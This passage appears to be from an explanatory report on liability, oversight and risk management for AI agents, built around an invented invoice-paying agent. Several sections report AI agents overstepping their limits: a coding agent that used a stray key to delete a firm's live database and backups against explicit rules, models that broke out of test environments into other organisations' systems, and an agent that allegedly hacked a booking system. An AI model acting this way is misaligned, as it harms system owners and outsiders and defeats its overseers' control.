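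On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the applicants' newer claims, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California's anti-discrimination law doesn't cover applicants outside the state who want jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it could, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. Workday calls the allegations false and maintains that its tools don't make hiring decisions. The case is still at an early stage, and the ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

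If the applicants win, vendors whose software takes over part of an employer's decision may be liable to the people affected. Even then, the firm that sells the invoice agent would not automatically be liable to the chair supplier. American employment discrimination law specifically covers employers' agents, but no similar statute protects suppliers from software that rejects their invoices.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

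California has turned the result in Moffatt into a general rule for civil lawsuits. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The rule covers both the laboratory that trained a model and the company that deployed it.

The law leaves every other defence in place. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The defence the law removes, blaming an autonomous AI, had never succeeded as far as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew. The claimant still has to prove the whole case, and one supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, stressed that the bill would not make that any easier.

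The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The enacted text states that defendants may still raise all three, which largely addresses the objection.

If the chair supplier sued the invented company in California, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had chosen to pay the thief. It could argue that the supplier's weak email security was partly to blame. It could also argue that the fraud was unforeseeable, but that would not be very convincing because sending false bank details is an old trick.

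AB 316 bars defendants from pleading that the model acted on its own, but they may still plead that its behaviour was unforeseeable. Courts will have to decide whether a company needs to foresee the exact error or only the general kind. If the general kind is enough for liability, this defence will be weak for any company that uses a language model to make payments, because language models are known to make mistakes. If the exact error is required, defendants will regain much of the defence that AB 316 removed.

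### Ferguson's hammer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can act against unfair and deceptive business practices under existing law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that AI agents have "wills and desires of their own" at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He said that when AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, audit trails later showed that someone had instructed them. An audit trail is a protected record of what an agent was told, was permitted to do and did. Ferguson compared agents to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

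The comparison works well when an agent breaks into a website because someone told it to, but less well when the agent chooses a harmful step that nobody asked for. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the firm's live database, which also erased the backups. This took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

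Brinsa answers that people had still given the agent its power. The key allowed deletion, and the cloud platform didn't require confirmation. On this view, people can be responsible for the access they give an agent as well as for their instructions. This suits the invoice example better than Ferguson's version, because nobody at the company told the agent to pay an invoice twice, but the company gave it the credentials to do so.

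Ferguson's record suggests that he would not pursue every AI developer, although his remarks might sound like a promise to do so. In September 2024, when he was an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa summarises the dissent, a company that sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should answer for misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. Ferguson did support the FTC's case against DoNotPay, brought the same day, for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

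In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency did so because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know what its users would do.

The two positions are compatible because Rytr sold a tool that its customers used. On this view, a deployer that directs an agent faces a greater risk of FTC action than a vendor with no reason to expect misuse. The position is less clear when a laboratory runs its own agents, since it both makes and uses the tool.

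Ferguson made these remarks at a conference, so they aren't a binding rule, and a court would look at the statute and the facts. Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless argues in *A view from DC* that the emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard", under which companies need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. "Standard" is too strong a word for one official's remarks, but the advice to keep such logs is sound, because a company without them can't show what it told its agent to do.

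### The Hugging Face incident and the problem of intent

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. No person had directly instructed them to, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

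This description seems to conflict with Ferguson's claim that audit trails reveal instructions. Both may be true in a sense, because a person can set an agent a goal without choosing or expecting the method it uses. For example, someone can tell an agent to pass a hacking test without telling it to hack Hugging Face.

The distinction matters under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, considers it certain that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter someone else's systems would commit a crime. The law is less clear when an agent does the same thing. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed at the Senate hearing that agents don't act independently of their creators, but pointed out that the statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. The model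 is not a person, and the engineers may have intended only a test.

Ohm's point concerns civil and criminal hacking laws. Companies could still be liable for negligence, which requires no intent. A victim of a break-in could argue that the company failed to contain its test properly. Intent may also become easier to prove, since a company that repeats a test after its agents have broken out once will find it harder to claim surprise. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise warns that existing law may offer no clear answer.

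A lawsuit over the incident will test part of this. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for damages, so nobody would be compensated even if it won. Liu notes that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

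By 23 July, the White House was monitoring the OpenAI incident and members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, a request that often precedes an investigation. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and planned to seek testimony from executives. In early December, House Democrats signalled that they would also investigate AI firms, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*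 (2026).

The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

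These inquiries concern laboratories that were testing their own models, but companies that use agents for tasks such as paying invoices also have a reason to follow them. If a regulator or court explains what reasonable containment of an agent looks like, claimants will cite that explanation against these companies too.

### What directors owe

When an agent costs a company money, shareholders may ask whether the directors should have prevented the loss. Directors owe their duties to the company, so a shareholder usually sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company rather than to the chair supplier.

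Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have the Caremark duty to set up a reporting system. A director can breach this duty by never setting one up, or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. The claimant has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most such claims fail.

Some shareholder suits do get further. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case go ahead because the complaint supported the inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that only makes ice cream.

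An invoice agent that loses €500,000 a year probably matters little to a large company. But the same agent could in principle make €5 million of wrong payments in a day, and a smaller company might not survive that. The smaller company's directors would be wise to have someone report the agent's errors to them, and to record what they did about each report. The weekly check described earlier could supply the figures, but it would protect the directors only if a bad result reached someone with the power to stop the agent.

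Directors also make decisions, such as whether to use agents at all. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally don't second-guess a board's decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that AI weakens the reasons for this rule. Courts defer to directors because the decision is the directors' own judgement, even when it turns out badly. If directors effectively leave the decision to a system they neither understand nor question, there may be no human judgement to defer to, in which case the rule would protect them for abdicating the decision.

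Montagnani and Passador would keep the rule without creating new duties. They think deference remains justified where AI informs human judgement instead of replacing it. They also warn that the AI Act's documentation requirements may lead to what the scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which paperwork replaces thought. Continuous verification carries the same danger, because a board could build up a record of oversight just by glancing at a green light every month.

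One objection is that directors have always relied on things they don't fully understand, such as engineers' reports and financial models. Montagnani and Passador accept that boards may delegate analysis and routine work, so their argument depends on where delegation ends and abdication begins. Langenbucher (2024), in *Ownership and Trust*, offers one way to draw that line. She distinguishes board decisions, which directors must fully own, from decisions by officers and employees. She rejects the view that boards may never use an AI whose workings they can't inspect, and proposes that courts apply low, medium or enhanced scrutiny when boards use AI to inform a decision.

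Her distinction fits the invoice example. Boards don't decide whether to pay €1,840 for chairs, so the agent doesn't replace the directors' judgement when it pays the invoice. The directors may have decided to deploy the agent and to let it pay up to €5,000 without approval, and they can explain those decisions without understanding the model. Montagnani and Passador's concern would apply if the directors had asked another AI system whether to deploy the agent and adopted its answer without discussion.

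### The sold-out fitness class

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person to make room. Axios reports the case only briefly, and who is responsible depends heavily on the details.

By Ferguson's hammer analogy, the user would be responsible because he gave the instruction. But he asked for a place in a class, which people often get legitimately when someone cancels. If he didn't know the agent could break into the system, he probably didn't intend the break-in. Ohm's problem would then arise under a law like the American one, though an Australian court would apply Australian law. The answer would change if the agent had described its plan and he had approved it.

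It is also hard to call the user negligent, because an ordinary customer can't test an agent's behaviour or limit what its software can do on a website. The company that built the agent can do both, and it had more reason to foresee the problem, especially if the incident came after the summer's disclosures. Lior thinks leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. That seems right here, though the user should at least give back the place.

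A rule like AB 316 would stop both the user and the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but each could still blame the other. The person who lost their place in the class might not find it worth suing either of them. The EU directive would not help, because a missed class is not an injury, property damage or lost data. A negligence claim would be worth little more than the price of the class. The booking company has a better claim if it had to pay someone to investigate and repair its system.

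The user's position would be much weaker if he were a business. Suppose the invented company tells an agent to get 40 chairs delivered by Friday, and the agent breaks into the supplier's order system and postpones another customer's delivery. That customer may lose a week's trade. The company chose the agent, gave it tools and credentials, and could have tested it or required approval for unusual steps. A court that excused the man in Australia could reasonably hold the company negligent, even if both had typed similar requests.

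## Listing, ranking and pricing the risk of each model

A company that will have to pay for its AI agents' mistakes can estimate the cost in advance. Banks have long done this for the mathematical models they use to approve loans and detect fraud, a practice called model risk management. Model risk is the possibility of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. To manage it, a company lists its models, ranks them by the harm they could do and estimates what each might cost. It then decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it, insure against it or refuse to run the model, and specifies when, or after what event, it will review that decision.

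### The inventory

Banks call the list an inventory. For AI it should have a separate entry for each use of a model, since the same model may pay invoices in one department and summarise meetings in another. The entry for the invoice agent might begin like this:

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Purpose | To match and pay supplier invoices, but not to place orders or edit the supplier file |
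| Model version | The dated version that the company approved |
| Data | Invoices, orders, delivery records, bank details, past payments |
| Permissions | Start payments of up to €5,000, write to the ledger, send email |
| Supplier | The firm that sells the agent, and the laboratory whose model it calls |

When a laboratory announces that it will retire a model version, the company can search the inventory for every agent that depends on that version. The purpose entry also states what the agent should not be used for, because staff tend to find new uses for a tool that works. For example, a buyer might start asking the invoice agent which suppliers to drop, although nobody has tested it for that task.

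Making the list complete is the hard part. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article from 2026, asks whether banks can account for every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work computers. Purchasing records won't show these, because employees can open free accounts without a manager's approval. The article also proposes a good test of ownership, which is whether the bank can name one person, not just a committee, who answers for each agent.

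### How banks came to manage model risk

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. American Banker describes it as a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much different investments would lose value together, and acted on the results without enough independent challenge.

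SR 11-7 gave a central role to "effective challenge", the regulators' term for critical review by people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to have them fixed. At the invented company, the manager who bought the invoice agent would be a poor reviewer, especially as their bonus depends on the clerks' hours it saves. A junior accountant may be independent and know invoices well, but probably can't stop the launch. A small firm could ask its outside accountant to review the agent and agree beforehand not to switch it on until the accountant is satisfied.

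On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk comes from factors such as the model's complexity and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model's output and how important its purpose is. A highly material model needs rigorous oversight, but a bank may do little more than record an immaterial one, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

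The regulators also want banks to assess their models together, since several may share the same data or assumptions. This reasoning also applies to AI agents. If a company's invoice, payroll and purchasing agents all call the same laboratory's model, one bad update could disrupt all three at once, and a separate risk estimate for each agent would not show this.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The invented company isn't a bank, so it can use whichever parts of the guidance are helpful.

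### Why the new guidance leaves out AI agents

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

A bank's invoice processing could therefore fall outside the guidance both before and after an AI agent takes it over. The guidance doesn't count a program that follows fixed rules as a model, and it excludes agentic AI.

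Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but a weaker reason to leave out general principles, such as independent review and comparing a model's output with what happened, because these will apply to next year's models too. American Banker's article similarly accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents.

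A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, is more sympathetic to the regulators. It agrees that banks still have to manage the risk, but argues that they can hardly validate a model before deployment when the vendor keeps updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it. That seems too pessimistic for an agent with a narrow job, since a company can test a dated version on last year's invoices before using it to pay new ones. SR 26-2 also allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished validating it. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to those involved and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely, an approach that would also suit many agents.

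When the regulators issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). DefenseStorm (2026), a security company that serves banks, noted that the request had not appeared by mid-June. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described it as planned on 9 July. It is unclear whether the request has been published since then.

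Two other consultations are easy to confuse with it. In March 2021, five federal agencies asked banks about AI (Troutman, *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). In September 2026, regulators invited comments on proposed guidance about outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They extended the deadline in November.

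Meanwhile, examiners have started work without the answers. By June, they were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI in general, taken from a recent executive order.

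The OCC's framework covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It sets no requirements for banks, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that it shows what examiners may consider. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want more than this and have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

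### Sorting models into tiers

A risk tier determines how much attention a model gets. The OCC (2026) suggests basing the tier on the possible consequences of a failure, how much the system does on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. Morrison Foerster lists further factors from the framework, including whether an action can be undone, how sensitive the data is and how broad the system's permissions are.

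The invented company could manage with three tiers:

| Tier | What the system can do | Example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Move money or change important records without a person approving each action | The invoice agent | Independent review before use, a loss estimate, weekly checks |
| Medium | Affect outsiders, but only after a person has checked its work | An assistant that drafts letters to suppliers | Tests by the owner, a sample of letters every quarter |
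| Low | Help with internal work that is easy to correct | A tool that summarises meetings | An inventory entry and a yearly look |

The low tier matters as much as the high one, because reviewers who must study every meeting summariser have less time for the invoice agent. According to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, also favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses.

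A company should set the tier by the most serious factor, not by an average. Averaging would cause the same problem as the weighted trust scores discussed earlier, since low data sensitivity doesn't make a stolen payment easier to recover. The reviewer should also have the final say on the tier, because a manager in a hurry has a reason to describe a high-risk agent as medium-risk.

### Why the average loss is not enough

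For the high tier, the company also needs an estimate in euros. The usual starting point is the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over many years:

expected yearly loss = expected number of events per year × average cost of each

The expected loss from the invoice agent's everyday errors is 1,250 × €400, or €500,000 a year, as before. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a thief uses the agent to steal €2 million. At the €5,000 limit, the theft would take at least 400 payments, fewer than the agent makes in half a day. The fraud adds 0.01 × €2 million, or €20,000, to the expected loss, bringing the total to €520,000. Fraud makes up less than 4% of that total.

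The fraud has a much lower average annual cost than everyday errors, but it is harder to budget for. If everyday errors occur independently and each costs exactly €400, they will cost between about €472,000 and €528,000 in 95 years out of 100, so the company can budget for them. A misread invoice layout would break the assumption of independence and produce a much worse year. The fraud's average of €20,000 a year comes from losing nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €2 million in the other one, which would bankrupt a firm that could raise only €1.5 million.

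Ranking risks by their average losses can therefore lead a small firm to fix the wrong one first. Suppose it can afford only one of two equally priced projects. One would prevent a tenth of the everyday errors and save €50,000 a year. The other would prevent the fraud and save an average of €20,000 a year. A firm with €1.5 million has good reason to choose the second, because it could survive another year of everyday errors but not the fraud. A company with €100 million should probably choose the first, which saves more on average.

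The inventory should therefore show each model's largest plausible loss next to its expected loss, and compare the larger figure with what the company could afford to lose. Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, a bank may likewise monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

### How uncertain the 1% is

The company can count its everyday errors, but its 1% yearly chance of fraud is little more than a guess. Even five years without a fraud would be weak evidence for it, because if the true chance were 10% a year, the company would still have a 59% chance of seeing none in that time (0.9 to the power of 5). Other companies' losses are some guide, but those companies have different controls, and the models and the thieves' methods keep changing.

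It helps to try several values:

| Yearly chance of the fraud | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €2,000 | 1% |
| 1% | €20,000 | 10% |
| 5% | €100,000 | 40% |

Everyday errors have the higher expected loss in every row, and the yearly chance of fraud would have to reach 25% for fraud to match them. The uncertainty therefore hardly affects a ranking by expected loss, but it greatly affects a small firm's estimated chance of surviving ten years.

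The company can limit the €2 million loss more easily than it can find out whether the 1% is right. For example, it could set the payment system to send no more than €200,000 a week in total to new or recently changed accounts until a person has reviewed them. If someone does this every week, a thief who relies on such accounts can steal at most €200,000. If the chance of fraud stays at 1%, the expected loss falls by only €18,000 a year, but a firm with €1.5 million would now survive the theft.

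### Accept, reduce, insure or refuse

Insurance is a poor way to cover everyday errors, because an insurer that expects to pay out €500,000 a year will charge at least that, plus its own costs and profit. The company does better to reduce the errors as long as doing so costs less than it saves, and to accept the rest. For example, a check that costs €100,000 a year and prevents half of the errors avoids €250,000 in losses, a net saving of €150,000.

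For the fraud, it can make sense to pay an insurer more than the expected loss. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, so that each further euro matters less the more one already has. A company with wealth W that follows his rule, and faces a loss L with probability p, should pay at most this much for full cover:

W × (1 − ((W − L) / W)^p)

With €2.5 million, the company should pay up to about €40,000 a year, twice the expected loss, to insure against the fraud. With €100 million, it should pay barely more than €20,000, so it probably won't buy insurance. Bernoulli's rule is only one way to value risk, and these results depend on the uncertain 1% estimate. But the rule shows why a small firm and a large one can reasonably make different decisions about the same agent.

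Refusing to run a model also carries risk. American Banker's second article gives the example of a bank that can't use AI to find weaknesses in its own software because its approval process is too slow, while attackers use similar tools without waiting for approval. If the invented company refuses the invoice agent, its clerks will process the invoices instead and pay some of them twice.

### What suppliers and insurers will pay

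A supplier's contract usually caps what the supplier has to pay if something goes wrong. American Banker's article gives 12 months of fees as a typical cap. If the invented company pays €60,000 a year for its agent, that cap would cover at most 12% of a year's losses from everyday errors or 3% of the loss from the fraud. The company would probably get less, because it would have to show that the supplier broke the contract, and many suppliers don't promise that a model's output will be correct.

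Some contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses of the other party. Suppliers most often give one for claims by outsiders, such as a claim that the software infringes a copyright. An indemnity of this kind doesn't cover a company's own loss from paying for the same chairs twice.

A customer that can't negotiate a higher cap may still get better information. Under SR 26-2, banks should validate the models they buy and continue to monitor them, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. For a company with an invoice agent, a promise of 30 days' notice before any change of model may be worth more than doubling a €60,000 cap, because it gives the company time to test the new version.

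Insurers have also become more cautious about AI. According to American Banker's article, since 1 January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy terms, to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The wording is optional, so a company has to read its own policy to see whether it applies. The article also cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but without the starting number it is hard to tell how common they are.

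This exclusion matters less for the invoice agent because general liability insurance mainly covers other people's claims for injury or property damage, while the agent's mistakes mostly lose the company's own money. Crime or cyber insurance is more likely to cover the €2 million fraud, but such policies often have a much lower limit for payments that a thief tricks someone into making. The company should ask in writing whether the policy covers payments made by software that a thief has tricked, since older wording may assume that the thief tricked an employee.

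Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such cover depends on an agreed measure of performance. If the invoice agent's agreed error rate were 0.5% and it rose to 1%, a policy that covered the company's own losses might pay for the increase, but the company would still bear the original €500,000 a year. To make a claim, the company would need reliable records of its error rate before and after the change, which regular checks can provide.

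### When to reopen the decision

Each decision needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away for the invoice agent and a year for the meeting summariser. Some events should reopen it sooner. The OCC's framework suggests a new assessment whenever a material change occurs. For the invoice agent, that would include a new model version, a higher payment limit or access to another system. A fraud attempt should also count, even if it fails, because it is evidence about the 1%. So should a change in the insurance policy, because an AI exclusion added at renewal increases the company's risk even if the agent hasn't changed.

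### An accurate model that pays and a weak one that drafts

Suppose the company has to decide which of two models needs more attention. The invoice agent runs on a cheap model that handles 99.5% of invoices without a costly error. A weaker model drafts 50 letters to suppliers a day and gets 20% of them wrong. A clerk reads every letter before it goes out and spends two minutes correcting each bad one.

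The drafting model is wrong 40 times as often, but its ten bad letters a day take up only 20 minutes of the clerk's time. At €30 an hour, that costs €2,500 a year, against €500,000 for the more accurate payment model, which also carries the risk of the €2 million fraud. The OCC similarly concludes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. In SR 26-2, the regulators warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

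A company that reviews only expensive software would miss this, because the payment model might cost too little to need a manager's approval. Ranking the models by accuracy would put the two in the wrong order.

The drafting model's cost is low only if the clerk reads its drafts before sending them. If she gets used to sending them unread, ten bad letters a day will reach suppliers, and one of those letters may accept a price rise that the company had refused. The model would then belong in the high tier, although nobody had changed its permissions. Even a careful clerk would miss some dangerous mistakes, such as a subtle one in a contract clause that only a lawyer would notice.

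Accuracy still matters a great deal when comparing models for the same job. If the company put the weak model in charge of payments and the model made costly errors on 20% of invoices, there would be 200 such errors a day, and the company would lose €80,000 a day.

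## Testing an agent before it is put to work

The comparison of the paying model and the drafting model used assumed error rates. Before an agent has paid any invoices, nobody knows how often it will get one wrong, so the company has to estimate the error rate by testing. Assurance is evidence, gathered by a stated method, that supports a specific claim about a system. Assurance testing produces this evidence by running the system on chosen cases and grading the results.

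A capability benchmark scores models by the share of a fixed set of tasks they complete. It can help a company decide which models to try, but it doesn't test them on the company's own invoices, and it usually tests them without the tools, instructions and permissions the company will add. A product demonstration is even weaker evidence, since it shows only that the agent can handle an invoice the vendor picked.

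Researchers have produced many more benchmarks than assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking a claim to the evidence for it. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers and classified 105 as mainly about how agents behave. Of those 105, 97 contributed a benchmark or similar scored test, and none contributed an assurance case. Only 14 of the 262 papers dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the work, and a single reviewer chose the papers.

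### From a claim to a release decision

A company can test a claim about an agent only if the claim is precise enough to turn out false. For example, it could claim that the agent, with a named model version and its current instructions and permissions, makes a costly error on fewer than 1% of the invoices the company normally receives. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose recording the limits of such a claim in an "operational envelope", which lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how much it may do without approval. The test results don't justify trusting the agent with anything outside the envelope.

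The next step is to build realistic test cases. The company's best source is its own past invoices, because clerks have already handled them. A random sample shows how well the agent performs on the usual mix of invoices. The company should also collect difficult cases, such as part-deliveries and pairs of invoices that bill for the same goods. It should report those results separately, because an agent that fails on a tenth of the hardest invoices may still fail on very few of the ordinary ones. Cases in which someone tries to deceive the agent need separate methods.

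Small changes to a test case can also reveal weaknesses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by rephrasing instructions, changing date formats, reordering the fields in a tool's data and making tools time out. None of these changes alters the right answer, so a reliable agent should do about as well as before.

Tests also need to reflect local details. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where it processed real cases but its output had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test with English names would not have revealed the fault.

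The company then runs the whole workflow in an environment where no money can move. Many failures come from how the PDF converter, the model and the payment tool work together, so testing each one separately is not enough. The simulated tools must also be realistic. For example, the real payment system might send €1,840 to the chair supplier but time out before confirming it, and the agent may then try again and pay twice. A simulated tool that always returns "paid" would never reveal the double payment, so the company needs a test copy of the payment system that keeps account balances and sometimes times out.

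Grading should cover side effects as well as the intended outcome. An agent may pay the right amount but also email one supplier's bank details to another. At the end of the run, an ordinary program can compare the balances, ledger entries and supplier file with what they should be, which is safer than relying on the agent's account of what it did. A person or another AI model has to judge whether an email was appropriate, though a model can make mistakes.

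An AI grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent makes five costly errors on 1,000 test invoices, and the grader catches 80% of real errors but wrongly flags 1% of good results. It will flag about 14 invoices, only four of which contain real errors. Without review, the grader's count would be almost three times the true number of errors. A person can quickly check all 14 flagged invoices, but that check would still miss the fifth error.

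### Setting the threshold

The company should set the pass mark before it sees any test results, and should base it on cost. Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, reject one that passes fewer than 80%, and leave anything in between to a person. They call these figures illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%. If every failure were an error costing €400, an agent that handled 1,000 invoices a day with a 95% pass rate would make 50 errors a day, costing €20,000.

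A threshold can also apply to the agent and its human reviewers together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this approach with 16 agent systems on 750 medical record audits. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was, and a rule determined which answers a clinician would review. The researchers chose the cheapest rule that met the threshold on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on different cases.

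On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Two models with nearly the same benchmark score therefore differed by 96 reviews per 1,000 cases, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Most of the paper's authors work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and stands to gain if customers want more than a benchmark score. The result also comes from only one kind of work, and a 76% target would be far too low for payments.

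When an agent changes, the company has to decide which tests to repeat. Tuan and Sanyal would cancel an agent's approval whenever its code, its model or the description of its industry's rules changes. This rule is simple to enforce, but stricter than necessary when a change provably leaves the model's input the same. Old failures are worth keeping as test cases because a new version may bring them back, but the company needs a fresh random sample to estimate the new error rate.

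### How many clean trials are enough

An agent that gets through a test without a mistake may still make mistakes later. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a series of tests with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI control systems, uses the exact formula for a simulated robot. At a lower confidence level of 90%, it takes about 45 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%.

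For the invoice agent, which handles 1,000 invoices a day, the bounds are:

| Invoices tested | Costly errors found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad invoices a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 600 | 0 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1,200 | 6 | Just under 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |

An agent could therefore handle 300 test invoices without a failure and still get ten a day wrong in use. The test is also not a reliable way to distinguish the invented agent from a perfect one, because an agent that fails on 0.5% of invoices has a 22% chance of handling all 300 correctly (0.995 to the power of 300). Such an agent would cost the company €500,000 a year.

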